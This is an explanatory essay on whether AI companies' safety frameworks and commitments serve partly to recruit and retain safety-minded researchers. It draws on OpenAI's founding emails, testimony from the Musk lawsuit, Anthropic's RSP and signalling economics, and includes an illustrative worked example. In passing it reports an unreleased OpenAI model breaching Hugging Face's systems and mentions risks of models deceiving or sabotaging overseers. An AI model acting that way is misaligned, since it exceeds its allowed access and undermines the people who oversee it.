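# AI safety commitments as signals to employees and prospective researchers

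## What safety frameworks are and who reads them

A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its AI models for severe risks and on the safeguards it will apply. A model might, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or sabotage the people who oversee it. The best-known frameworks come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. One explanation, among others, is that they were writing partly for the people they wanted to hire and keep, many of whom worry about these risks.

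### What a framework contains

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and finds nine recurring elements, which fall roughly into capability thresholds, tests, safeguards and governance.

A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model gained it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, covers AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed its thresholds, so someone at the company has to judge how much help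 is significant.

The evidence for that judgment comes from tests. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It also sets alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Testers have to push the model hard, with extra tools and computing power, because a weak test would make it look safer than it is.

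If a model crosses a threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Other safeguards limit what users can do with the released product. For its weapons threshold, Anthropic lists filters on dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted customers, and bounties for people who find ways around the filters.

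The governance rules in a safety framework set out who makes decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and then inform the board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk assessments in some circumstances and describes the practice as an experiment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of that company's framework, criticises its continued reliance on internal judgment.

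OpenAI's handling of a model named Astra illustrates how the parts work together. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. Critical is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework, and it calls for safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had put its strictest security rules on work involving Astra and had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Astra was only part of the reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On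 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model.

### Which companies have one

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind was third, with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks that same month at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, and four more joined later.

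By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework: the three pioneers plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Six signatories had not, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

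All twelve documents cover safeguards on released models and some kind of accountability. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. METR counted Anthropic in both groups based on version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced.

| Company | Framework | First version | Latest numbered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
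| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 (15 April 2025), revision announced August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |

These texts change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026, and its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach beyond its current framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Anthropic and OpenAI each openly call their framework a "living document", and Google DeepMind expects its own to "evolve substantially". Still, a researcher who takes a job after reading one of these policies may find a different one in force a year later.

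### The audiences

Governments are an obvious audience for safety frameworks and helped to shape them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes responsible capability scaling, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) presented its framework as progress on pledges it had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Voluntary frameworks also became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

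But regulators are unlikely to be the only readers the companies have in mind. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to address Californian and European legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. Still, a company may hope that its voluntary framework will influence future laws, and Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry guide its public policy work.

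Rivals read the frameworks too. Google DeepMind's framework cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policy pages in a footnote, among the sources that informed it. Since 2023, Anthropic has described its goal as offering an example that other companies could draw on. This is partly strategic, since both Anthropic and Google DeepMind argue that some precautions do little good unless competitors adopt them as well.

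Customers and investors read safety frameworks for more practical reasons. A biology company that buys access to a model will want to know whether the filters would block its work and whether it could get an exemption. An investor will want to know how much safety measures cost, which can be a lot. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored, and reported that tighter security had caused great cost and delays to its research. Most of the general public probably learns about these policies through the news, if at all.

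The remaining readers are the company's own staff and the people who might join them. Anthropic clearly has its staff in mind. It wants the verdicts of outside reviewers to carry weight "in the eyes of the public as well as our employees", and some clauses of the RSP give rights to staff and job candidates. This does not show that recruitment is the purpose, because a framework is also a set of working instructions. Anthropic describes its published safety goals as a "forcing function" for work that several teams must do together, sometimes ahead of commercial priorities. A company would need to tell its staff about such goals even if it were not hiring.

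Employees and job seekers differ from the other audiences because they can see some of what happens inside the company and because the company needs their work. An engineer may know whether a test took place before or after a launch and whether the result changed the launch date, which customers rarely know. Job seekers see much less, though they can ask friends at the company before they sign. Disappointed members of the public have little to withhold from an AI developer, but a researcher can refuse an offer, or leave and take their knowledge to a competitor.

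### Precise promises and vague ones

A safety commitment is any public promise a company makes about safety, whether in a framework, a charter or an announcement. Some of the most consequential commitments appear outside the frameworks. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN).

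How much a commitment tells its readers depends heavily on the wording. Here are two from the frameworks:

- Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months."
- OpenAI: it will not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized".

Anyone can check the first commitment against publication dates. Anthropic's initial report dates from February 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from August. The second commitment is vague, in that its wording lets informed readers disagree about whether the company has broken it, and they do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents version 2 as bringing stronger requirements for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version's clearer structure, but objects that its sections on safeguards don't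 specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards will work, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

A company can use vague wording without intending to mislead. Google DeepMind, which relies on the phrase "acceptable level" of risk, explains that the science of risk assessment is young and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Precise commitments also have a drawback for companies, since they make lapses easier to detect than a phrase such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" does. Under the first RSP, Anthropic had to repeat certain evaluations every three months. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had once finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work.

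A promise can also be precise without being binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, lists a method for finding holes in the company's own weapons filters, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic finished it in October 2026. The RSP describes such goals as "not hard commitments", so missing the date would have embarrassed the company but would not have been a breach.

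Some frameworks also contain escape clauses, which let a company set a promise aside under stated conditions, such as a rival racing ahead. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Google DeepMind may take rivals into account when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing a model adds little danger if similar ones are already public with few protections. Anthropic defends its condition on similar grounds, arguing that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic's first RSP contained a firmer promise to pause if safeguards fell short, but the company dropped it in its February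 2026 rewrite.

These differences in wording matter to safety-minded researchers, meaning those who consider how an employer handles severe AI risk when choosing a job. They may turn down other offers because of a company's promises, and may then spend years making its models more capable. Do AI companies make safety commitments partly to recruit and keep these researchers, and do they succeed? When do these researchers accept a vague promise, and when do they penalize a company for breaking one?

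## The claim that companies make safety promises partly to recruit

### Four premises

The argument that AI companies use safety commitments to recruit has four premises:

1. Capable AI researchers are scarce, so companies compete for them.
2. Enough of these researchers care about severe risks from AI to affect who wins that competition.
3. They judge employers partly by what the employers promise in public.
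4. Companies know all this and write their promises accordingly.

OpenAI's early emails document the competition for researchers. In February 2016, when OpenAI was two months old, its co-founder Greg Brockman sent Elon Musk, who was funding it, a list of what rivals paid. One Google researcher earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and Facebook had verbally offered someone else about $1.25 million. OpenAI was offering new hires $175,000 in salary and a $125,000 bonus. Musk told Brockman to offer more, saying OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or lose to DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that OpenAI published or that came out through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

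The premise about severe risk doesn't require most researchers to be safety-minded. If a company needs thirty specialists, and ten of the best will only work for a careful employer, it has a reason to look careful. But those ten must also care enough about safety to give something up for it. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. Perhaps the mission had satisfied everyone in other respects, or perhaps it mattered less than money to the people OpenAI lost.

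Researchers can also care about risk without paying much attention to published promises. They might rely instead on friends at the company or on their opinion of its leaders. So the argument needs a separate premise about whether candidates read and believe the promises.

The last premise is about companies' motives. It could be true even if the previous premise were false, because a company only has to believe that candidates weigh its promises. Conversely, candidates might join a company because of a policy that its executives wrote with regulators in mind. Evidence about why researchers take jobs therefore can't settle why companies make promises.

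### Purpose, foreseen benefit or effect

People who say that a company makes safety promises "to attract talent" may mean any of three things.

| Reading | What it claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The hope of hiring or keeping people influenced whether the company made the promise, or how it worded it | Drafts and messages from the people who wrote it, or wording that they changed to please candidates |
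| Foreseen benefit | The company expected the promise to help with hiring, but would have made the same promise anyway | Recruiters or executives citing the promise to candidates, without signs that hiring shaped the text |
| Effect | People joined or stayed because of the promise, whatever the company expected | Candidates' own accounts, offers they turned down, surveys |

A company's purpose in making a safety promise is the hardest thing to establish, because it depends on what the company would have written if hiring had not been a concern. Former employees can explain why they joined and what recruiters told them, but unless they helped write the promise, they have to infer the reasons behind it. The word "partly" makes the claim easier to support, since recruiting only has to be one of several reasons.

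None of these readings implies that a promise is insincere. A firm that offers a four-day week to attract staff normally intends to provide one. A company can also make an empty promise for reasons unrelated to hiring, such as pleasing a regulator. Some of OpenAI's critics accuse it of using its promises to recruit and also of not meaning them, and the two accusations need separate evidence.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about hiring

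The clearest evidence of a recruiting purpose comes from the weeks before OpenAI's launch in December 2015. Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and said it should appeal to researchers, or at least to "the subset we want to hire". Musk proposed a version for the general public, with a link to a longer, more detailed one for recruiting. On 8 December he said of the opening paragraphs, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

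Musk's draft of those paragraphs described a nonprofit with no obligation to make money. He conceded that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best people in the field. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, rewrote the middle and kept the lines about pay and structure. Those lines are unusually direct evidence that a public promise was meant for recruits. But the promise was about nonprofit status and broad benefit, and neither draft of the opening mentions severe risk.

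Altman had proposed something closer to a safety commitment on 20 November, in a message that OpenAI has itself published. Under his plan, OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and "we will reference this in the researchers' employment contracts". Altman gave no reason for the idea. It could have been a recruiting promise, since it would have put a safety rule into a document that every new researcher signs. But employment contracts also bind employees, and he may have wanted to stop researchers from releasing dangerous work on their own.

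The best-known of these emails dates from 2 January 2016. A correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published version, had warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world less safe, and Musk forwarded the warning to his co-founders. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, largely accepted it. He reasoned that if AI became very powerful very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied to the email with "Yup".

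VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* lists the exchange first, and Internal Tech Emails, an online archive, includes it among the documents from Musk's lawsuit. The exchange shows a founder valuing a public principle because it helped with hiring, while already expecting to drop it. Critics now suspect something similar about safety commitments. However, openness was not a safety commitment, and Sutskever regarded safety as the reason to give it up.

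The founders also did not hide that OpenAI's openness might end. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, explaining that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research in the short term but might later hold back dangerous technology. Musk approved the answer, which gave the benefit to the world as the reason for openness and did not mention recruiting.

OpenAI relied on pay as well as its principles to keep its founding team. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. He thought his recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. About an hour later he reported that the team was in high spirits and welcomed DeepMind's offers, because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The next day OpenAI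 raised every founding member's salary by $100,000 and asked each of them to personally promise to ignore counteroffers.

By 2018, safety had a larger place in the founders' thinking about reputation. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," Brockman wrote to Musk on 31 January. Musk had used the phrase in a 2017 call, according to notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Brockman thought that to keep the high ground, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put increasing effort into controlling AI, where other institutions had only a "fig leaf". He also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He seems to have been worried about safety and also to have seen how a reputation for it could help the organisation. His email dealt with donors, board members and governments as well as staff, so recruiting was at most one use of that reputation.

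Two months later, Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The draft included a safety commitment that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Altman's covering note asked for "any thoughts" and did not mention hiring. This is weak evidence of his motive, since the note was one line long and Musk had already left the board. Still, the founders' frankest remarks about recruiting concern the launch and the policy of openness, not the Charter.

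In March 2019, OpenAI drafted an announcement of a for-profit subsidiary that would cap the returns of its investors and employees. According to the draft, the new structure would let OpenAI attract people with "startup-like equity", and every employee and investor would sign an agreement putting the Charter first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. The final sentence said that OpenAI was hiring. At the very least, whoever wrote that sentence expected some readers of the commitments to be job seekers.

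### What former employees told a court

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that is supposed to balance profit with social goals. The new company would take full operational control, and the nonprofit would keep shares in it. Musk, by then the owner of a rival AI company, was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief, which would have let them comment on the case without being parties to it.

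Former OpenAI employees described the nonprofit's control as a key recruiting tool, especially for candidates who worried about AI safety, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Some of these candidates had reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep development ethical. The former employees also said that executives kept stressing this structure to people who had already joined, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition*, an unsigned news item, adds that the brief covered recruiting conversations and a staff meeting with Altman in late 2020.

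If this account is right, it supports both the effect and the foreseen benefit, because people joined for the structure and recruiters would not have brought it up unless the company knew it helped. It is weaker evidence of purpose, because the founders chose the nonprofit form in 2015 and the twelve worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. The twelve were also far from a random sample of OpenAI's staff. Most had held jobs in safety or policy, and all objected to the restructuring strongly enough to go to court, so their account doesn't show how many of OpenAI's other engineers cared who controlled the company.

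One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, went further in a sworn declaration. He first described the agreements that OpenAI had required of departing staff, who had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this practice, but documents then surfaced with his signature on them. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Markov concluded Altman had lied to employees and was probably lying about other important matters, including the company's commitment to its Charter. Markov called the Charter a smoke screen that helped to "attract and retain idealistic talent" but did not really restrain the company's growth. Futurism quotes him as saying that OpenAI had presented the Charter as the foundation for all its strategic decisions. He added that the restructuring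 plan had convinced him further.

Markov thus claims both that the Charter served to recruit and that the people who wrote it didn't mean it. His evidence is indirect. An employee who catches an executive in one lie has good reason to trust that executive less on other subjects, but the lie doesn't show that the Charter was a recruiting device from the start. OpenAI's leaders could have meant it in 2018 and abandoned parts of it once it became expensive, and the restructuring would look much the same either way. However, Markov was describing his own workplace when he wrote about how OpenAI presented the Charter to its staff, and the other former employees' account of the nonprofit structure fits with his.

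He was working for Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, when he signed the declaration. But he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He wrote on X that the filing was about keeping the nonprofit in control and had nothing to do with Musk.

OpenAI did not respond directly to the accusations about Altman. It said that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same, and it pointed out that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", was itself a public benefit corporation. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the legal form is disqualifying, but it doesn't address what recruiters had told candidates about nonprofit control, which Anthropic had never offered.

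Two days earlier, in its filing in the case, OpenAI (2025) had argued that the restructuring would help it compete for capital and "top talent". The former staff, however, described the nonprofit's control as an advantage in hiring. Both may have been right about different people. A safety-minded researcher might value the nonprofit's veto, while an engineer choosing between two large pay packages might care more about what the shares would be worth. OpenAI seems to have decided that it had more to gain from the second kind of candidate, or at least that disappointing some of the first was acceptable.

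The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the former employees' brief, noting that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. Her ruling has no bearing on whether the assertions were true.

The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Some of the evidence on recruiting there also pointed to pay. The founders had wanted a for-profit entity to attract top talent, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with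 OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

One advantage of the emails over what people said during the lawsuit is that they predate it by years. They are still a selection, since Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each released messages that suited their side.

### Anthropic's need to keep its staff

In November 2025, a similar accusation against Anthropic circulated on online forums used by many safety-minded researchers. According to the argument, much of Anthropic's staff shares the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Anthropic needs these people and their loyalty, so it is under strong pressure to appear to share their values, whatever its leaders would do in a crisis.

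The main evidence for this claim is a promise that Anthropic allegedly made in its early years. Two early investors left conversations with Anthropic's leaders believing that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and critics say that job candidates heard the same thing. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own description pushed the frontier. Some Anthropic employees have replied that staying behind the frontier was a priority for a while but never an explicit commitment.

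The pressure on Anthropic is probably real, but it doesn't reveal much about its leaders' motives. Leaders who shared their employees' values would publish much the same promises as leaders who only needed to look as if they did. In a company full of safety-minded people, some of them will also be writing the policies. The critics recognise this problem and ask Anthropic's staff to compare how likely the company's record would be if its leaders were honest with how likely it would be if they cared mainly about winning and had to hide this from employees who cared about safety. The comparison is sensible, but its result depends entirely on whether Anthropic really has a record of broken promises.

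Other forum members dispute that. They reply that leaders of AI companies sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and that the accusers mix what they know with what they infer. They also argue that calling a company "untrustworthy" means little without comparing it to other AI companies, or to companies in general. One of these members disclosed that about two-thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares, so they had no obvious financial reason to defend Anthropic.

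Another reply is that intent doesn't matter. If Anthropic made a clear statement and then acted against it, an employee has reason to doubt the next one, whether the leaders lied or reconsidered. This may well be the more useful view for someone deciding whether to take a job, but it abandons the claim that companies make safety promises partly to recruit, which is a claim about intent. Musk's own email about the purpose of the 2015 announcement is much stronger evidence for that claim than an argument from incentives.

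### The case against: three goals that leave recruiting out

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of safety frameworks and pitch it to companies, gives the most direct account of their origins. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) lists three original goals, and recruiting is not one of them.

The first goal was to make companies work harder on safeguards. A company that has declared a model with certain abilities unsafe to train without certain protections should hurry to get them ready, because falling short of its own standard would be embarrassing. The second was to try out practices that could later become law. Regulators find it easier to require a precaution that several large developers already take. The third was to build agreement about the risks by encouraging companies to connect tests of dangerous abilities to specific ways a model could cause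 harm.

Karnofsky also says that a large voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal. He quotes METR's introduction to the idea, which supports him because it suggested that companies include an escape clause. A company that used the clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was no longer scaling safely. Under the original design, then, companies did owe their employees an honest explanation.

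Karnofsky has a stake in this account. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the firm promise to pause. He wrote on the day the rewrite was released, for readers he expected to be upset, and the change is easier to defend if pausing was never central to the original goals. He had less reason to be selective about recruiting, since hardly anyone was accusing the inventors of frameworks of designing a hiring tool. He also says he speaks only for himself.

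The larger limitation is that Karnofsky explains why people proposed frameworks, and companies may have had different reasons for adopting them. He and METR had to pitch the idea, and his account doesn't rule out that a chief executive who heard the pitch agreed with all three goals and also noticed that the policy would please the company's researchers.

Karnofsky never set out to help anyone recruit, but his first goal, the forcing function, may depend partly on companies' wish to attract and keep researchers. Embarrassment only works if a company cares what somebody thinks of it, and a company that loses researchers' respect could find it harder to hire.

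Karnofsky also describes what Anthropic's RSP did inside the company, and his account is some evidence against the harshest version of the recruiting claim, that the policy is only for show. He believes Anthropic's models became harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without something very much like the RSP. This took a lot of dull coordination. One team had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, while others dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, or made sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. Karnofsky isn't sure the result justified the effort. He is less positive about security, where he worries that the RSP drew attention to a few particular measures and away from many small, unglamorous improvements.

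A safety policy can attract people to a company and also direct their work once they arrive, and it may attract them because it directs their work. A document meant only for recruiting would not need to cause as much trouble as these policies do.

Karnofsky concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself to pause on its own under some conditions, and he writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Someone who joined in 2024 could reasonably have believed the promise was firmer than its designers meant it to be. Such a misunderstanding could have affected recruiting without anyone at Anthropic intending it.

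### How far the OpenAI evidence applies to safety frameworks

Very little of the evidence of a recruiting motive concerns safety frameworks. Sutskever was writing about openness, Markov about a charter, and the twelve former employees mainly about who controlled the company. Only Karnofsky described how frameworks came about, and he doesn't mention recruiting.

Some of the older evidence still applies. Altman and Brockman, who had been discussing the effect of public principles on hiring since 2015, were still among OpenAI's leaders when it published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. They very likely foresaw that a safety policy would have a similar effect. The Charter's promise to stop competing also resembles the pause commitment in Anthropic's first RSP. Both signal to researchers that the company would, at some point, put safety ahead of winning.

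OpenAI's circumstances in 2015 were unusual, however, because it could not match what Google and Facebook paid, and its founders openly offered a cause as partial compensation. By 2023 the leading developers could offer both a cause and high pay. Google DeepMind fits the recruiting explanation least well. OpenAI's founders described it in their emails as the rich rival that could outbid everyone, yet it also published a framework, in the same month as the Seoul pledges. A framework is also an unusual form of advertising. Musk wanted a few stirring paragraphs that everyone would read, whereas the typical framework is a long technical policy, though safety-minded researchers are probably the people most likely to read all of it.

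For frameworks, the best-supported of the three readings is that companies foresaw a recruiting benefit. Anthropic's policy has passages on employees and job candidates, which show that the company had such readers in mind. Recruiting was plausibly also a purpose, especially at companies whose staff care a lot about safety, but most of the evidence for that concerns OpenAI's early years rather than frameworks. Drafting records from 2023 could supply direct evidence, as Musk's email does for the launch of OpenAI. One example would be a message asking for firmer language on pausing because candidates kept bringing it up in interviews.

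## When a promise tells a job seeker something: a worked model

A safety promise can be good evidence about a company even if the company wrote it to attract recruits. How much it tells a job seeker depends on whether a company that cared little about safety would have made the same promise. Economists call this a signalling problem. A signal is an observable act that changes what others believe about a hidden trait, which here is how much a company will give up for safety.

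### Spence's model of education

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, set out the standard model. An employer can't tell how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out until well after hiring them. But it can see the applicant's education. Spence showed that employers can use education to identify productive people even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people need less time, effort or money to acquire it.

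In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else:

- A less productive applicant who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Without studying they get 1, so they don't study.
- A more productive applicant who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. That is more than 1, so they do.

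The employer's rule proves accurate, so the employer has no reason to change it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would sort the applicants equally well, though a higher one wastes more of the productive applicants' time.

This is a separating outcome, because only the productive applicants send the signal. Spence's model also allows a pooling outcome, in which both kinds of applicant send the same signal and the employer learns nothing from it. If the two groups are equally large and the employer requires only 0.4 units, it will pay people who meet the requirement their average value of 1.5. Everyone then studies, because the alternative is a wage of 1. The requirement can last indefinitely even though it doesn't help the employer identify productive applicants.

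### The employer as the sender

Spence mentions in a footnote that applicants also know little about employers, but he doesn't pursue it. To apply his model to safety promises, we have to swap the roles. The company has the hidden trait and sends the signal, and the researcher judges it.

One part of the model no longer holds after the swap, because a careless company can publish a safety framework about as easily as a careful one. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, describes a similar problem with legal memos and computer code. These used to be evidence of skill because they were hard to produce, especially for someone incompetent. Generative AI has made persuasive documents easy for everyone to produce, so the paper argues that they no longer separate good providers from bad ones. Commitments that penalize the provider when the work goes wrong, such as a warranty,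 can still separate them.

A safety promise works more like a warranty than a degree, because the company bears most of the cost only if it breaks the promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "tying hands" in a policy brief on signals in AI, and gives public commitments to test models as one example. It distinguishes tying hands from sunk costs, which the sender pays from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities. Education in Spence's model is a sunk cost.

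Spence needed a sunk cost in his model because his applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers, by contrast, hire continually and have reputations to lose.

But a company can't suffer for breaking a promise until the promise applies, and many promises in safety frameworks apply only once a model crosses a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Keeping such a promise can take a lot of work. OpenAI said that its tighter security after Astra took "substantial engineering work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

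### Which workers a responsible employer attracts

Job seekers have hidden traits too, and a company may want to know which of them are conscientious. It can find out by screening, which means offering terms that only some kinds of people will accept.

Brekke and Nyborg (2008), in *Attracting responsible employees*, modelled a labour market in which only some firms are socially responsible and workers differ in how much they need to think of themselves as responsible people. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, explains that a responsible firm pays less than its rivals, so people who care only about money don't apply. Those who do apply give up income for the sake of their principles, and the same principles make them work harder when nobody is checking.

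If productivity depends enough on effort that employers can't observe, responsible firms can drive all the others out of business, even when many workers have no moral motivation. But this separation is not guaranteed. An earlier version of the model, *Moral hazard and moral motivation* (Brekke and Nyborg 2004), also allowed for pooling.

Nyborg adds that this matters little where a firm can easily monitor its staff and pay them by results, but a great deal where an irresponsible employee could make large personal gains or threaten the firm's existence. AI research seems closer to the second case. A manager can't easily tell whether an experiment failed because of bad luck or poor work, and an employee with access to a model's weights could do enormous damage by stealing them.

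The theory fits the OpenAI of 2015 better than it fits today's frontier developers. OpenAI paid less than its rivals then, but today's frontier developers pay so much that even people with no interest in safety have good reason to apply. A safety promise may still attract safety-minded researchers to these companies, but it won't keep the others away.

In Brekke and Nyborg's model, workers also know which firms are responsible, but a researcher reading a safety framework is still trying to find that out.

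### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

- 40% of companies are sincere, meaning that they will keep a safety promise when it comes due. The other 60% will break it.
- If job seekers are certain that a company is sincere, it gains 50 in hiring. Partial belief is worth its proportion, so a company that job seekers consider 40% likely to be sincere gains 20.
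- The promise comes due with probability 0.5.
- If staff recognise a breach, the company loses 150, because some of them leave and good candidates go elsewhere.
- Staff recognise 90% of breaches when the text is precise, and 20% when it is vague.

A company that makes no promise gains nothing and risks nothing.

With precise text, an insincere company that makes the promise can expect to lose 0.5 × 0.9 × 150 = 67.5. It would gain only 50 even if job seekers trusted it completely, so it doesn't make the promise. Only sincere companies do, so job seekers can safely believe the promise.

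With vague text, an insincere company's expected loss is only 0.5 × 0.2 × 150 = 15. If every company makes the vague promise (a pooling outcome), job seekers learn nothing from it and still think each company is 40% likely to be sincere. That belief is worth 20 to the company, so an insincere company gains 5 by imitating the sincere ones.

A dispute in February 2026 shows why staff may miss a breach of a vaguely worded commitment, or see one that didn't happen. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework requires at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune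 (2026). It said it had tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report released with the model. An employee who had read only the framework could reasonably have taken either side.

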